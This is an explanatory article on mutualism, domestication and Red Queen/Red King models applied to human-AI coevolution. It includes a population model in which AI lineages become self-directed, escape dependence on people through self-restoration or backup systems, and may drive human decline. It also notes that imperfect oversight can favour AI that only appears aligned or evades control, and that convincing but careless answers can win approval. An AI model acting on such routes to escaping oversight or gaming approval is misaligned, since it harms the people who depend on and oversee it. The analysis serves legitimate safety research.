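# Mutualism, symbiosis and domestication as models of human-AI coevolution

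## Mutualism, parasitism and domestication: the terms and their use for AI

Mutualism, symbiosis and domestication are concepts from biology that some researchers also use to describe the growing dependence between people and artificial intelligence (AI). All three concern species that have come to live in close association. Mitochondria, the structures in cells that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. People carry gut microbes and raise crops and animals that have changed over thousands of years of farming. Biologists call it coevolution when each partner evolves in response to the other.

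AI lends itself to the comparison because AI systems also have ancestors. Developers build a new system from an earlier one's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), training methods or design. Successive systems linked in this way form an AI lineage. People decide which systems to keep and copy, and they supply the chips, electricity and data. A growing number of people in turn rely on the systems for work and advice. Biologists have long studied what keeps a partnership good for both sides, what turns it harmful, and how one partner gains the stronger position. Their findings apply to humans and AI only to the extent that this relationship resembles the biological ones.

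### Symbiosis, fitness and welfare

Symbiosis means two species living in close, lasting association, whether or not both benefit. Most adults, for example, carry mites around their eyelashes and never notice them.

Biologists classify such associations by their effect on each species' fitness, or success in leaving descendants. In mutualism, each species raises the other's fitness, as when a bee drinks a flower's nectar and carries its pollen to the next flower. In parasitism, one species gains fitness at the other's expense, as head lice do by feeding on a child. In commensalism, one species gains while the other neither gains nor loses.

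These labels are hard to apply because they describe the net effect of everything the partners do to each other. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, give the example of farming, which brought people more carbohydrate but also worse teeth and shortages of vitamins and minerals. The measles virus also most likely came from a virus of cattle. More food therefore does not prove that farmers and their cattle are mutualists. The supplement to their paper, *Evolving around humans*, states that identifying the type of relationship requires measuring its effect on the fitness of both populations. Showing that people finish their work faster with AI does not meet that requirement.

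Welfare is how well an individual's life goes for that individual, and it is separate from reproductive success. A dog in constant pain has poor welfare however many puppies it produces. Either measure can be high while the other is low. A neutered house cat may live very comfortably, but it can produce no more offspring. Lord and colleagues mention dogs that breeders selected for deformed skeletons and that rarely produce healthy pups without a vet. Such a breed can still multiply as long as vets help and buyers want the puppies. A statement that humans would "benefit" from AI could therefore mean that there would be more people or that people would live better, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

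### Three definitions of domestication

In its broadest sense, domestication is the evolution of one species in an environment that another species has made. Biologists disagree about whether it also requires one species to control the other's reproduction.

The plant geneticist Michael Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, defines domestication as coevolution that arises from a mutualism in which one species controls another's fitness to obtain resources or services from it. The definition doesn't require human intention, so it covers farmers who change a crop without planning to and ants that tend fungi for food. Commensal species and weeds don't count as domesticated, and humans probably don't either, since no other species has controlled human fitness.

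Lord and colleagues leave both control and mutualism out of their definition of domestication. They define it as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an anthropogenic niche, meaning living conditions that human activity creates. A population is domestic once it cannot sustain itself anywhere else, because outside the niche its deaths outnumber its births. Part of their case against control is that between 76 and 83 percent of all dogs live outside direct human control, and that large populations of pigs, goats and cats thrive although people try to cull or sterilize them. They also argue that the way people use an animal today is a poor guide to how its domestication began. Chickens came to live near people because dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, and more than 500 years passed before they became part of the human diet.

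This definition gives some unfamiliar results. Horses are not domestic, because herds sustain themselves without people. Bed bugs probably are, because their populations live only in human structures. So are the strains of bacteria that ferment milk and have lost the genes for fermenting other foods. An animal's status can also depend on where it lives. In a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, cameras running for 4,000 nights recorded cats only at farms still in use. In Australia, where cats do not face their natural competitors, some populations sustain themselves in remote desert.

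Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose the broadest definition of domestication in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*. They compared published definitions going back to 1865 and found nine conditions that scholars attach to the word, among them benefit to humans, intention, control and ownership. They kept two, that the change must be heritable and that it must occur across a population. They define domestication as any change in heritable traits over time that results from interactions with humans. This includes changes in garden weeds, in birds that have evolved calmer responses to people at feeders, and in humans themselves.

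The definitions divide familiar cases as follows.

| Case | Purugganan: control of fitness | Lord and colleagues: cannot persist outside a human-made niche | Spengler and colleagues: heritable change from interaction with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | Domesticated | Domestic | Domesticated |
| Horses | Domesticated | Not domestic | Domesticated |
| Bed bugs | Not domesticated | Domestic | Domesticated |
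| Fungi that ants farm | Domesticated | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Humans | Doubtful | Outside the definition | Domesticated |

Each proposal has drawn objections. Charles Clement, who studies the plants of the Amazon, replied to Purugganan that domestication does not require control. But in a later essay, *Exploring the Semantic Bog of Definitions of Domestication*, Clement also criticized stretching the word to cover every interaction that involves humans, arguing that universal definitions hide human agency and cultural differences. Spengler and colleagues accept that their definition will cover more and more species, and see this as an advantage because it shows how far human influence on evolution reaches.

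Lord's group met several objections. The news report *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* (Brookshire, 2025) quoted the evolutionary biologist Eben Gering, who pointed out that ecologists already call a species that cannot do without human surroundings an "obligate synanthrope". Lord replied that the purpose was to equate the two. The archaeobotanist Amy Bogaard asked where a human niche ends, given that people are changing the climate everywhere.

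Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Invited reply*, called the scheme too complex and argued that, by Lord's test, protecting coyotes makes cats more domestic. Cats once lived deep in the forests of upstate New York but became rare there after conservation let coyotes return. Spengler and Oliveira also made two errors about the scheme. They wrote that Lord's group excludes body lice, but the group includes body lice and leaves out head lice. They also wrote that the group derives domestication from mutualism, which it declines to do. The coyote case does show, however, that the test measures an animal's surroundings as well as its evolution. That is a drawback for studying what selection has done to cats, but much less of one for asking whether cats could manage without people.

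The definitions use different criteria: who controls whose reproduction, who could not survive without whom, or who has changed because of whom. If people came to depend on AI completely but still decided for themselves when to have children, they would resemble a domesticated species in Lord's sense but not in Purugganan's.

### Machines as partners, from 1863 onward

In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals, and described the watch as a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that machines had evolved through their usefulness to people, as living things had through natural selection. He predicted that humans would eventually be to the machine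 "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off.

Butler thought it reasonable to expect kindness from machines because they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them, and people, who depend on their animals, on the whole treat them kindly. He added that machines could not eat people as people eat sheep. But depending on another party is a reason to keep it alive and breeding, which secures its fitness, and does not by itself give a reason to let it live well. To support his conclusion, Butler claimed that the human use of meat had added far more to farm animals' happiness than it had taken away. That is an empirical claim, which has to be tested by observing how farm animals live.

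Butler expected the dependence to be complete only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and machinery was already helping to make machinery. The letter ends by urging people to destroy every machine immediately, so it is hard to treat the hope of kind treatment as Butler's settled view. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) repeats the hope in nearly the same words but attributes it to others, and the speaker there calls the future they accept "dishonourable". The writer George Dyson borrowed the letter's title and outlook for a 1997 book on the evolution of mind and computers.

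By 1990 the machines in question were computers. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) predicted that a new class of organisms designed by humans would emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They expected these organisms to evolve very fast because their evolution would be partly Lamarckian. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Genes do not work that way, but culture does, and so does engineering, where a designer can correct a fault in the next model.

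Farmer and Belin called the opening stage "symbiotic Lamarckian evolution", in which one species modifies the genome of another "for the mutual advantage of both". They wrote that people had in a sense always done this with technology, and gave the car as an example, with its blueprints as the genome. Computer viruses were closer to life because they copied themselves, but even these evolved mainly through human programmers. Farmer and Belin assumed that the advantage was mutual. A better car benefits its buyer, but mutualism in the strict sense would require that cars help people leave more descendants. Farmer and Belin did not expect the arrangement to last. Control of the genome could pass to the machines, and machines that matched human abilities might then compete with people. They thought the outcome might be disastrous or splendid, depending on what people built first. In their essay,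 as in Butler's letter, the outcome depends on human control over how machines reproduce.

In the 2020s researchers began to apply the formal tools of evolutionary biology to AI. Lo and Zhao wrote a population model of humans and AI, and the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether the two could merge into a single evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on traits as a whole.

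### Positions that humans might hold

This literature compares humans to several kinds of biological partner, including hosts and organelles. A host is the larger partner, which the other lives in or on, as gut microbes live in people. If humans were the host, AI would live off human society and perhaps do work for it. An organelle is a part of a cell. Mitochondria are organelles that descend from free-living organisms, but they now pass from parent to offspring inside the cell and can no longer live outside it. If humans were like organelles, they would be working parts of a larger system that reproduces as a unit.

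Farmer and Belin described people as breeders, who choose which AI systems to copy, and alter the next generation to suit themselves. Butler's letter reverses the roles. As livestock, humans would be kept for what they supply, which in the letter is the labour of building, feeding and mending machines. Pets are kept mainly for company or pleasure, and may do no work. Butler's horses and dogs fall somewhere between livestock and pets.

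People could hold more than one position at once, or different positions at different times. For example, a breeder of AI systems can also be their host.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, such as which costs and rewards let a mutualism last, but not whether any real partnership meets those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can establish causes, and they let researchers store ancestors to compare with their descendants. Lord and colleagues cite a study that grew budding yeast for about 10,000 generations and used samples from early in the experiment to trace which mutations had raised fitness. Researchers can almost never compare crops and farm animals with their ancestors so directly, because any surviving wild relatives have kept evolving too.

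Genomes record what a lineage has gained and lost, so they can correct mistaken impressions from archaeology. Researchers recovered two genetically similar strains of yeast from ancient Egyptian beer vessels, but only one had genetic changes that suited it to brewing. Finding an organism in a human setting is therefore weak evidence that it has adapted to humans. Even with genomes, the cause and date of a genetic change can be uncertain. Spengler and colleagues regard increased production of amylase, a starch-digesting enzyme, in some farming populations as one of the few clear cases of humans evolving in response to crops, but Lord and colleagues cite research that places selection for this trait hundreds of thousands of years before agriculture.

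Field and clinical observations can show a partnership becoming harmful when conditions change, though the observer usually cannot control those conditions. Skeletons preserve traces of hunger and disease, which are evidence of how well early farmers lived, while counts of people or animals are evidence of fitness. Breeding experiments show how quickly selection for one trait, such as tameness, can alter a population.

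Trials and usage records provide direct observations of people using AI, but they cover only weeks or months. That is long enough to detect a lost skill or a change in mood, but far too short to detect a change in biological fitness. Measuring users also cannot settle whether AI lineages reproduce and inherit in the sense that the biological findings assume. That question requires conceptual analysis, and the answer determines how much of the other evidence applies to AI.

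## Mathematical models of what keeps a mutualism stable

In most mutualisms, each partner uses resources to supply the other. A partner that took the benefit and supplied nothing would keep those resources, so it should leave more descendants than its more helpful relatives and eventually replace them. Biologists call such a partner a cheat, without implying any intention. Yet many mutualisms have lasted for millions of years, and biologists use mathematical models to find out what could stop cheats from taking over.

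### Why cheating should win

Models of mutualism usually start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each either help or cheat. Little and Currie (2009), in *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships*, describe a game in which the player who receives help gains more than the player who gives it loses. If receiving help adds 4 points and giving it takes away 1, two helpers score 3 each and two cheats score 0. When a cheat meets a helper, the cheat gains 4 and the helper loses 1. Whatever the partner does, a player scores 1 more by cheating. Selection therefore produces a population of cheats that all score 0, although they would all score 3 if they all helped.

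Fukui (2014), in *Evolution of symbiosis with resource allocation from fecundity to survival*, reached a similar result for symbionts and their hosts. In the model, one strain of symbiont only takes from its host, while another also gives something back, which lowers its own fitness. If offspring scatter at random, both strains meet every kind of host equally often and so gain the same benefits. The helping strain then always declines, because only it loses fitness by helping. In most simulations where offspring could settle only on neighbouring sites of a small grid, the helping strain still failed. It spread when symbionts took from the host's fertility to prolong their own lives, and helpers gave up some of their own fertility to prolong the host's life.

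### How the benefit can return to the helper

Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, summarize the main explanations for why mutualisms remain stable, which Sachs and colleagues (2004) and Foster and Wenseleers (2006) had reviewed. The simplest is that helping may not disadvantage the helper. For example, some bacteria release waste that another species can use, and they would gain nothing by withholding this by-product benefit.

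Where helping does lower the helper's own fitness, some of the benefit has to come back to the helper for the mutualism to last. This can happen without any special behaviour by the partner, because a thriving partner has more to give in return. Biologists call this partner-fidelity feedback.

In partner choice, one species directs help toward partners that help it and away from those that do not. A sanction cuts off or harms a partner that fails to help. Legumes, such as peas and beans, feed the root bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. West and colleagues (2002) used a model to predict that a plant could gain by sending more food to its more helpful bacteria, even if this reduced the total number of bacteria. Foster and Kokko described partner choice as widespread, but three years later Little and Currie wrote that evidence for choice and retaliation between species was mostly lacking.

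Vertical transmission, the passage of a partner from parent to offspring, ties the reproduction of the two species together. A young queen of a fungus-growing ant species carries a pellet of fungus from her birth nest and starts a new garden with it. A fungus that weakened its colony would have fewer queens to carry it. Fukui cites models in which a shift to vertical transmission makes a parasite less harmful, but notes that the shift alone doesn't turn a parasite into a helper. Companies currently distribute AI systems to customers, so the spread of these systems doesn't depend on whether customers have children.

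Foster and Wenseleers found that a return from the partner favours helping only if enough of it goes to the helper or the helper's relatives and it arrives before the partners separate.

### How large the difference in reward must be

A short calculation shows how well partners must distinguish helpers from cheats. Let helping cost c, and let a reward worth r go to a helper with probability q and to a cheat with probability q′. On average, a helper gets qr − c and a cheat gets q′r. Helping pays when

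qr − c > q′r, or equivalently (q − q′)r > c.

If helping lowers an individual's net benefit by 1 and the reward raises it by 4, helping spreads only when the probability of reward is more than 0.25 higher for helpers than for cheats. A high probability of reward for helpers is not enough. If 90 percent of helpers and 70 percent of cheats receive the reward, helpers average a net benefit of 2.6 and cheats 2.8, so cheating spreads. If 50 percent of helpers and 20 percent of cheats receive it, helpers average 1 and cheats 0.8, so helping spreads.

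A sanction that harms cheats reduces the gap needed. If each cheat also has a 20 percent chance of losing 2, its average falls by 0.4, so any gap above 0.15 is enough.

For AI, the gap would depend on how well people can tell useful work from work that only looks useful. Suppose users approve 90 percent of careful answers and 75 percent of careless but convincing ones, and developers keep whichever system earns more approval for its cost. With the same cost and reward, developers would keep the careless system. With a larger reward, a smaller gap would be enough. But if users could not tell the two kinds of answer apart, no reward would be large enough to favor the careful system.

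### How partner choice can undermine itself

The calculation takes the partner's behaviour as given. But choosing between partners has a disadvantage too, so selection also acts on how choosy a species is. Foster and Kokko simulated this for a host and its symbionts over 2,000 generations. Choosiness directly reduced a host's fitness, and choosy hosts also lost some of their symbionts.

At first, choosy hosts did better because they kept more helpful symbionts. But this made cheats rare, and choosing then had drawbacks but no benefit. Hosts stopped choosing, and cooperation collapsed, first among the symbionts and then among the hosts.

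Cooperation lasted if less helpful symbionts kept arriving from outside. When immigrants made up one in 100,000 symbionts in each generation, cooperation collapsed. At one in 10,000 it rose and fell in cycles, and at one in 100 it was stable. Frequent mutations toward cheating also stabilized cooperation. By the same logic, people might stop paying to test AI systems if the systems almost always behaved well, although people, unlike the simulated hosts, can foresee this problem.

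Parasites from outside the partnership can also remove the advantage of cheating. Little and Currie simulated 10,000 players with 25 encounters each per generation, and added parasites that did more damage when a player cheated. Once the infection rate reached 51 percent, players that always helped could compete with players that always cheated. In a related experiment, the gardens of fungus-growing ants shrank most when the researchers combined infection with simulated cheating.

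### A mutualism without choice or sanctions

Partner choice and sanctions are needed only if partners would otherwise gain by cheating. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) tested whether cheats always gain without these controls in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability, extinction*. They modelled the trade between plants and root fungi, a partnership more than 400 million years old, without partner choice, sanctions or vertical transmission.

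In the model, one plant and one fungus live together for ten rounds. Both need carbon and phosphorus. The plant is good at collecting carbon and the fungus at collecting phosphorus. In each round they collect, trade, and then grow by the amount of whichever element they have less of, a rule known as the law of the minimum. If X is the size of the plant and Y the size of the fungus, then in round n:

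X(n+1) = X(n) + min[αX(n) + εY(n), (1 − γ)X(n)]

Y(n+1) = Y(n) + min[(1 − ε)Y(n), βY(n) + γX(n)]

The plant and the fungus both start at size 1, and final size counts as fitness. The plant's ability to collect phosphorus is α, and the fungus's ability to collect carbon is β, each between 0 and 1. The plant gives away a share γ of its carbon, and the fungus gives away a share ε of its phosphorus. A negative share means taking from the partner.

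A numerical example shows why cheating can fail. Let α and β both be 0.1. Without trade, each organism grows by 10 percent per round and ends at about 2.6. If each gives away 45 percent, both grow by 55 percent per round and end at about 80. A plant that kept all its carbon while the fungus went on giving would end at only about 13. In the first round, the carbon it kept would not make it grow faster than a plant that traded, because phosphorus limits its growth. The fungus would grow slowly, so it would have less phosphorus to give in every later round.

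Grasso and colleagues let the trading shares evolve for up to 2,000 generations under 231 combinations of α and β. A stable mutualism could evolve in 66 percent of them. In another 8 percent, the stable outcome alternated between mutualism and parasitism. In 25 percent, no trading strategy lasted, and one or both species died out. These percentages count combinations of assumed values, so they do not mean that two-thirds of real partnerships would be stable. The test of stability was also lenient, since only one of 36 simulations had to stay in place for 500 generations. But in most cases, a simulation that reached a stable mutualism never left it.

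The outcome also depended on how the two species started. If each began by taking from the other, each could gain by weakening the other in return, and the damage escalated until one or both died out.

The stable mutualisms depend on several assumptions. Neither organism can leave or find another partner, so an organism that harms its partner soon harms itself. They trade ten times, which allows enough time for this to happen. Each can also give away surplus it could not have used. Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that having several partners at once might destabilize the mutualism, and that being able to leave harmful partners might prevent some of the extinctions.

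An individual user and an AI system do not meet these assumptions well. People can switch between systems, and each system serves so many people that harm to one user hardly affects it. Humanity and AI as a whole come closer to meeting them, because AI still depends on people.

But mutualism in the model also became less stable as either partner became more self-sufficient. No arrangement lasted once α or β reached 0.95. A partner that changes much faster than humans could go from dependence to self-sufficiency before people adjusted. The model does not cover this, because it holds α and β fixed throughout each simulation.

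### How the slower partner can win the larger share

A stable mutualism can still be very unequal. In conflicts such as those between parasites and hosts, biologists expect the faster-evolving species to do better, an advantage they call the Red Queen effect. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that in a mutualism the slower-evolving species is likely to gain the larger share of the benefits.

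Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the underlying game. Each member of a species is either generous or selfish, and it meets one member of the other species. If at least one of the two is generous, both receive a benefit of 2. A generous individual pays a cost of 1, or half of that if its partner is generous too. An individual's payoffs are therefore:

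| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

Selfish individuals do better when more than two-thirds of the other species is generous, and generous individuals do better when fewer are. Evolution ends with one species entirely generous and the other entirely selfish. The generous species still gets a payoff of 1, more than the 0 each would get if neither gave anything. These payoffs represent fitness, so the species with the larger payoff does not necessarily live better.

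The relative speed at which the two species evolve affects which one becomes selfish. If half of each species is generous at first, generosity does better than selfishness in both and begins to spread. The generous share passes two-thirds first in the faster species. Selfishness then does better in the slower species, so generosity declines there before reaching two-thirds. The faster species now faces increasingly selfish partners and does best by staying generous.

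If both species start above two-thirds, selfishness spreads in both, and the faster species gains the advantage by becoming selfish first. But if all starting points are equally likely, both species start below two-thirds in four cases out of nine and above it in only one. The other four favour each species equally often. When Gokhale and Traulsen made one species evolve eight times more slowly than the other, most starting points led to the outcome that favoured the slower species.

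The University of Washington news release *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) reports that Bergstrom compared coevolution between mutualists to bargaining. In one mutualism, ants protect certain caterpillars from parasites, and the caterpillars feed the ants in return. The species that evolves faster gives in sooner to pressure from the other. In a book chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argue that a slowly evolving species can commit to its threats because it cannot quickly back down. Even so, Bergstrom did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution.

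Taken alone, this result implies that AI's rapid change would favour humans. AI lineages pass through many generations in one human generation, so AI would adapt to human demands long before humans adapted to its demands.

### When the faster partner wins

The advantage can shift to the faster-evolving species when more individuals interact at once. Gokhale and Traulsen extended the game to 20 players, with one generous individual still enough to produce the benefit. Selfishness was then the better strategy once about 6 percent of the other species was generous. Nearly all starting points were above that threshold, where the faster species became selfish first. With the same eightfold difference in speed, most starting points favoured the faster species. In some three-player versions that required several generous individuals, the share of generous individuals in each species cycled indefinitely.

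Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, added a shared reward that grows with the number of helpers. A large enough reward gave the advantage back to the slower-evolving species. A slow-evolving host with many fast-evolving symbionts gained the larger share, but the symbionts gained it when each also had many hosts, as root fungi do. Each AI system has many users and many people use several systems, which looks more like the second arrangement, where a fast-changing AI would gain the larger share. Gao and colleagues also found that when both species evolve equally fast, the one with fewer participants gains more, which could also favour AI if a few systems served many people.

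Why one species evolves faster also matters. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) compared four causes: shorter generations, more frequent mutation, stronger selection and a larger population. They also varied the payoff when both partners are generous. With that payoff at 1.5, as in the table, they confirmed the slower species' advantage over the first 50 generations, except that differences in mutation rate had no effect. With the payoff at 0.5, the faster species did better.

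Over much longer periods, both results reversed. Rare mutations occasionally moved the pair from one species' preferred outcome to the other's, so the starting point stopped mattering. Generation times and mutation rates then had almost no effect. A population that produced new variants more often was more likely than the other to move the pair into a stable arrangement, but also more likely to move it out, and the two effects cancelled. The strength of selection mattered far more. In one case with 100 individuals in each population, raising the strength of selection in one population from 0.15 to 0.16 changed the ratio of time spent in the two outcomes by 35 percent.

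For AI, these results imply that releasing new models rapidly would not by itself secure a larger share in the long run. How strictly developers discard poor models would matter more. But even in small simulated populations, the long-run pattern appeared only after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations, and in large populations under strong selection it can take too long to matter in practice. The outcome then depends heavily on the starting point, which for humans and AI would mean the terms on which the relationship begins.

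The relevant human speed may also be that of social change rather than genetic change. Veller and colleagues note that researchers have used the process at the core of their model to study imitation as well as biological evolution. People can change what they demand from AI by copying one another or passing laws, which can take months or years instead of generations. The gap in speed between humans and AI may therefore be much smaller than their generation times suggest.

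## A population model of humans and AI

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model mutualism between humans and AI. They start from Butler's suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because machines depended on them, and ask when natural selection among AI systems would produce such kindness.

### Instances, lineages and shocks

The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A large AI system counts as several instances, so the size of the AI population measures computing power. A lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited way of behaving, such as the members of one model family. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes roughly three months to a year. A human generation of 25 to 30 years would span about 25 to 120 AI generations.

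Each instance earns resources, such as revenue, that it can use to create more instances. An instance that takes the self-directed action spends all its resources on replication, while one that takes the aligned action spends a fraction c of them on a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. AI researchers usually call a system aligned if it pursues the goals that people intend, but here the word describes only a system's behaviour and its effects, not its goals. A lineage's aligned share, f, is the proportion of its instances that take the aligned action.

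In each AI generation, a shock hits every instance of a lineage at once with probability p. The shock could be a fault in the shared weights, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then survive and reproduce only if people restore them. People restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. At s = 0.9 they restore 90 percent of aligned instances and 10 percent of self-directed ones, while at s = 0.5 they restore both kinds at the same rate.

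A lineage may also be able to restore itself. Let hH be the number of instances in the next generation that human restoration adds for each instance people help, and hA the number that the lineage secures without them. Let m be the number that a self-directed instance produces in a normal generation. If people help only after shocks, the average instance leaves this many successors:

| | Shock | Normal generation |
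|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s·hH + hA | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)hH + hA | m |

### Why dependence alone does not favour alignment

Suppose aligned AI makes people healthier and richer, and they respond by building more data centres. If every lineage can use the new data centres, a lineage that did nothing for people gains as much as one that helped. The helpful lineage then falls behind because only it used resources to help people.

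The loss compounds quickly because AI generations are short. If alignment uses 5 percent of an instance's resources and people restore all instances equally, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 percent of its initial value over 50 AI generations, which could pass within a single human generation. Both lineages depend on people throughout, so Butler's argument also requires people to give more help to the lineages that help them.

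### Alignment as insurance

When people target their restoration, alignment lowers growth in normal generations but saves more instances after a shock, which Lo and Zhao call a hedge.

The insurance is valuable because population growth compounds, so a single shock can undo many good generations. Over 100 AI generations with two shocks, perfect targeting, no self-restoration and an alignment cost of 0.10, a fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock. In a fully aligned lineage, people restore every instance after each shock, but the lineage produces 10 percent fewer instances in each of the 98 normal generations. If only a fifth of a lineage's instances are aligned, people restore only that fifth, but the lineage produces only 2 percent fewer instances in each normal generation. It ends up about 170 times as large as the fully aligned one.

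Selection favours the aligned share that gives the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

Here r is 2s − 1, the difference between the probabilities that people restore an aligned and a self-directed instance. (In the earlier calculation of when helping pays, r was the size of a reward.) Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the favoured share:

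f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are more frequent or alignment is less burdensome. The formula then subtracts one term for human help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and a final term for the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human help less valuable.

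With a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, perfect targeting and no self-restoration give a share of 0.20. Even in these ideal conditions, then, four-fifths of instances are self-directed. The formula gives the following shares for other conditions:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 5% of human capacity | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
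| 100% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without self-restoration, alignment disappears when targeting accuracy falls to about 0.855. If targeting is perfect, alignment disappears when self-restoration reaches about 0.204 of human capacity. A lineage can therefore get most of its restoration from people and still gain nothing by helping them.

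These results leave out rewards in normal times. If people also give extra resources to the instances they judge to be aligned, selection favours full alignment when the reward multiplied by r is at least as large as the cost. This is the reward condition from the simpler models of mutualism. At a cost of 0.10 and an accuracy of 90 percent, a reward of 12.5 percent of an instance's normal output would be enough, however rare shocks were.

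### How much alignment human survival requires

Selection can favour some alignment and still leave too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned actions raise human population growth, that self-directed actions lower it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. With b for the benefit, d for the harm, g for human growth without AI and E for the strength of AI's influence, human growth is

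g + E[fb − (1 − f)d].

If AI's influence can grow without limit, the human population needs the aligned share of AI activity to be above d/(b + d). A required share of 0.10 means that an aligned action benefits human growth nine times as much as a self-directed action harms it. If benefit and harm were equal, at least half of all AI activity would have to be aligned. Restoration alone could not achieve that in the example above, where the aligned share reaches at most 0.20. If AI's influence has a ceiling, the required share is lower, because people's own growth can offset some of the harm.

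In the same example, targeting accuracy must exceed about 0.915 to reach a share of 0.10, even if AI cannot restore itself. If AI can restore itself at 5 percent of human capacity, the required accuracy rises to about 0.957. Above about 10 percent, even perfect targeting cannot achieve that share.

In the model, the human population keeps growing if the share is above the required level. For both populations to last, AI must also survive its shocks, and a lineage that cannot restore itself might not survive them. If the share is too low and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

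### How human help can stop favouring alignment

Growing autonomy is one threat to alignment, because a lineage could put resources into its own backup systems instead of services to people. Either would slow its growth in normal times and protect it from shocks, so selection favours whichever gives more protection per unit of resources. Suppose each instance that people restore adds one instance to the next generation. If alignment takes 0.10 units of resources and accuracy is 95 percent, alignment provides nine units of restoration per unit of resources. Selection favours alignment if backup systems provide eight, but if they provide ten, the aligned share drops straight to zero, so a small improvement in backup technology could end alignment suddenly.

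*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern without a population model. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part, and that this protection will weaken as AI replaces people. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment can disappear even while AI still needs people, if people do not direct their help accurately.

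Growth in the AI population can also spread human help too thinly. If the total amount of help is fixed, doubling the AI population halves the help available to each instance. A lineage that began with self-restoration at 5 percent of human capacity would pass the 20.4 percent limit once the AI population had grown slightly more than fourfold, even if its technology did not improve. The loss of alignment becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, shocks can shrink the AI population again, and alignment may return. This argument applies better to repair crews, chips and electricity than to software, since one patch can repair any number of copies.

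The remaining threat is free riding among humans. Checking how AI systems behave takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the alignment that results. Suppose some people check without error and everyone else restores instances at random. In the example with a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, more than 71 percent of people would have to check before selection favoured any alignment. If people who don't check receive the full benefit, they have more descendants than those who check, and checking dies out.

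Checking can persist if enough people already check and they keep enough of the benefit. In this model, people can stop checking even while self-directed AI is common, whereas hosts in Foster and Kokko's simulations stopped choosing partners because cheats had become rare.

The ability to manage without AI may erode too. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao suppose that only people who have kept this ability can reproduce when AI fails, but that keeping it lowers their reproduction at other times. Selection then favours a share of independent people equal to the probability of failure per human generation, divided by the fraction by which independence lowers reproduction. If failures occur in 3 percent of human generations and independence lowers reproduction by 30 percent, only 10 percent of people would be independent. More reliable AI would lower this share further.

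Lo and Zhao also find that imperfect human control can favour AI that only appears aligned or evades control, and that any alignment it achieves may fade once control ends.

### Why full dependence prevents human extinction

In the model, AI lineages that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive the human population to zero. As people become fewer, they can restore fewer instances, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. AI's influence on people then weakens, and human numbers recover. This happens even if the aligned share is too low to keep the human population growing while AI is abundant.

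In one simulation the aligned share was 0.20, below the 0.32 that people needed. Human numbers fell, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and the AI population began to grow again. People in such a cycle avoid extinction but may go through repeated declines, and the model doesn't measure how well they live. It also lets a population become arbitrarily small and still recover, which real populations can't always do. And it treats the harm from AI as a gradual change in population growth, so it can't rule out a single catastrophe that kills everyone before the loss of human help affects AI.

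When AI can partly restore itself, the outcome may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, each with a different random sequence of shocks. They assumed that a larger human population could restore more AI, which makes alignment more valuable. In 52 percent of the runs, the aligned share rose above the level needed to secure human growth within ten human generations. In one successful run, five shocks during the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In an unsuccessful run with only one early shock, AI became abundant too soon, and human decline then weakened AI's reason to help.

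### A model with governance built in

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models the same relationship without natural selection. Each human and each AI system has levels of physical security, trust and social acceptance, and each AI system also has a level of development. These levels influence one another through a network. People supply AI with data, energy and maintenance, and AI supplies people with information and physical work.

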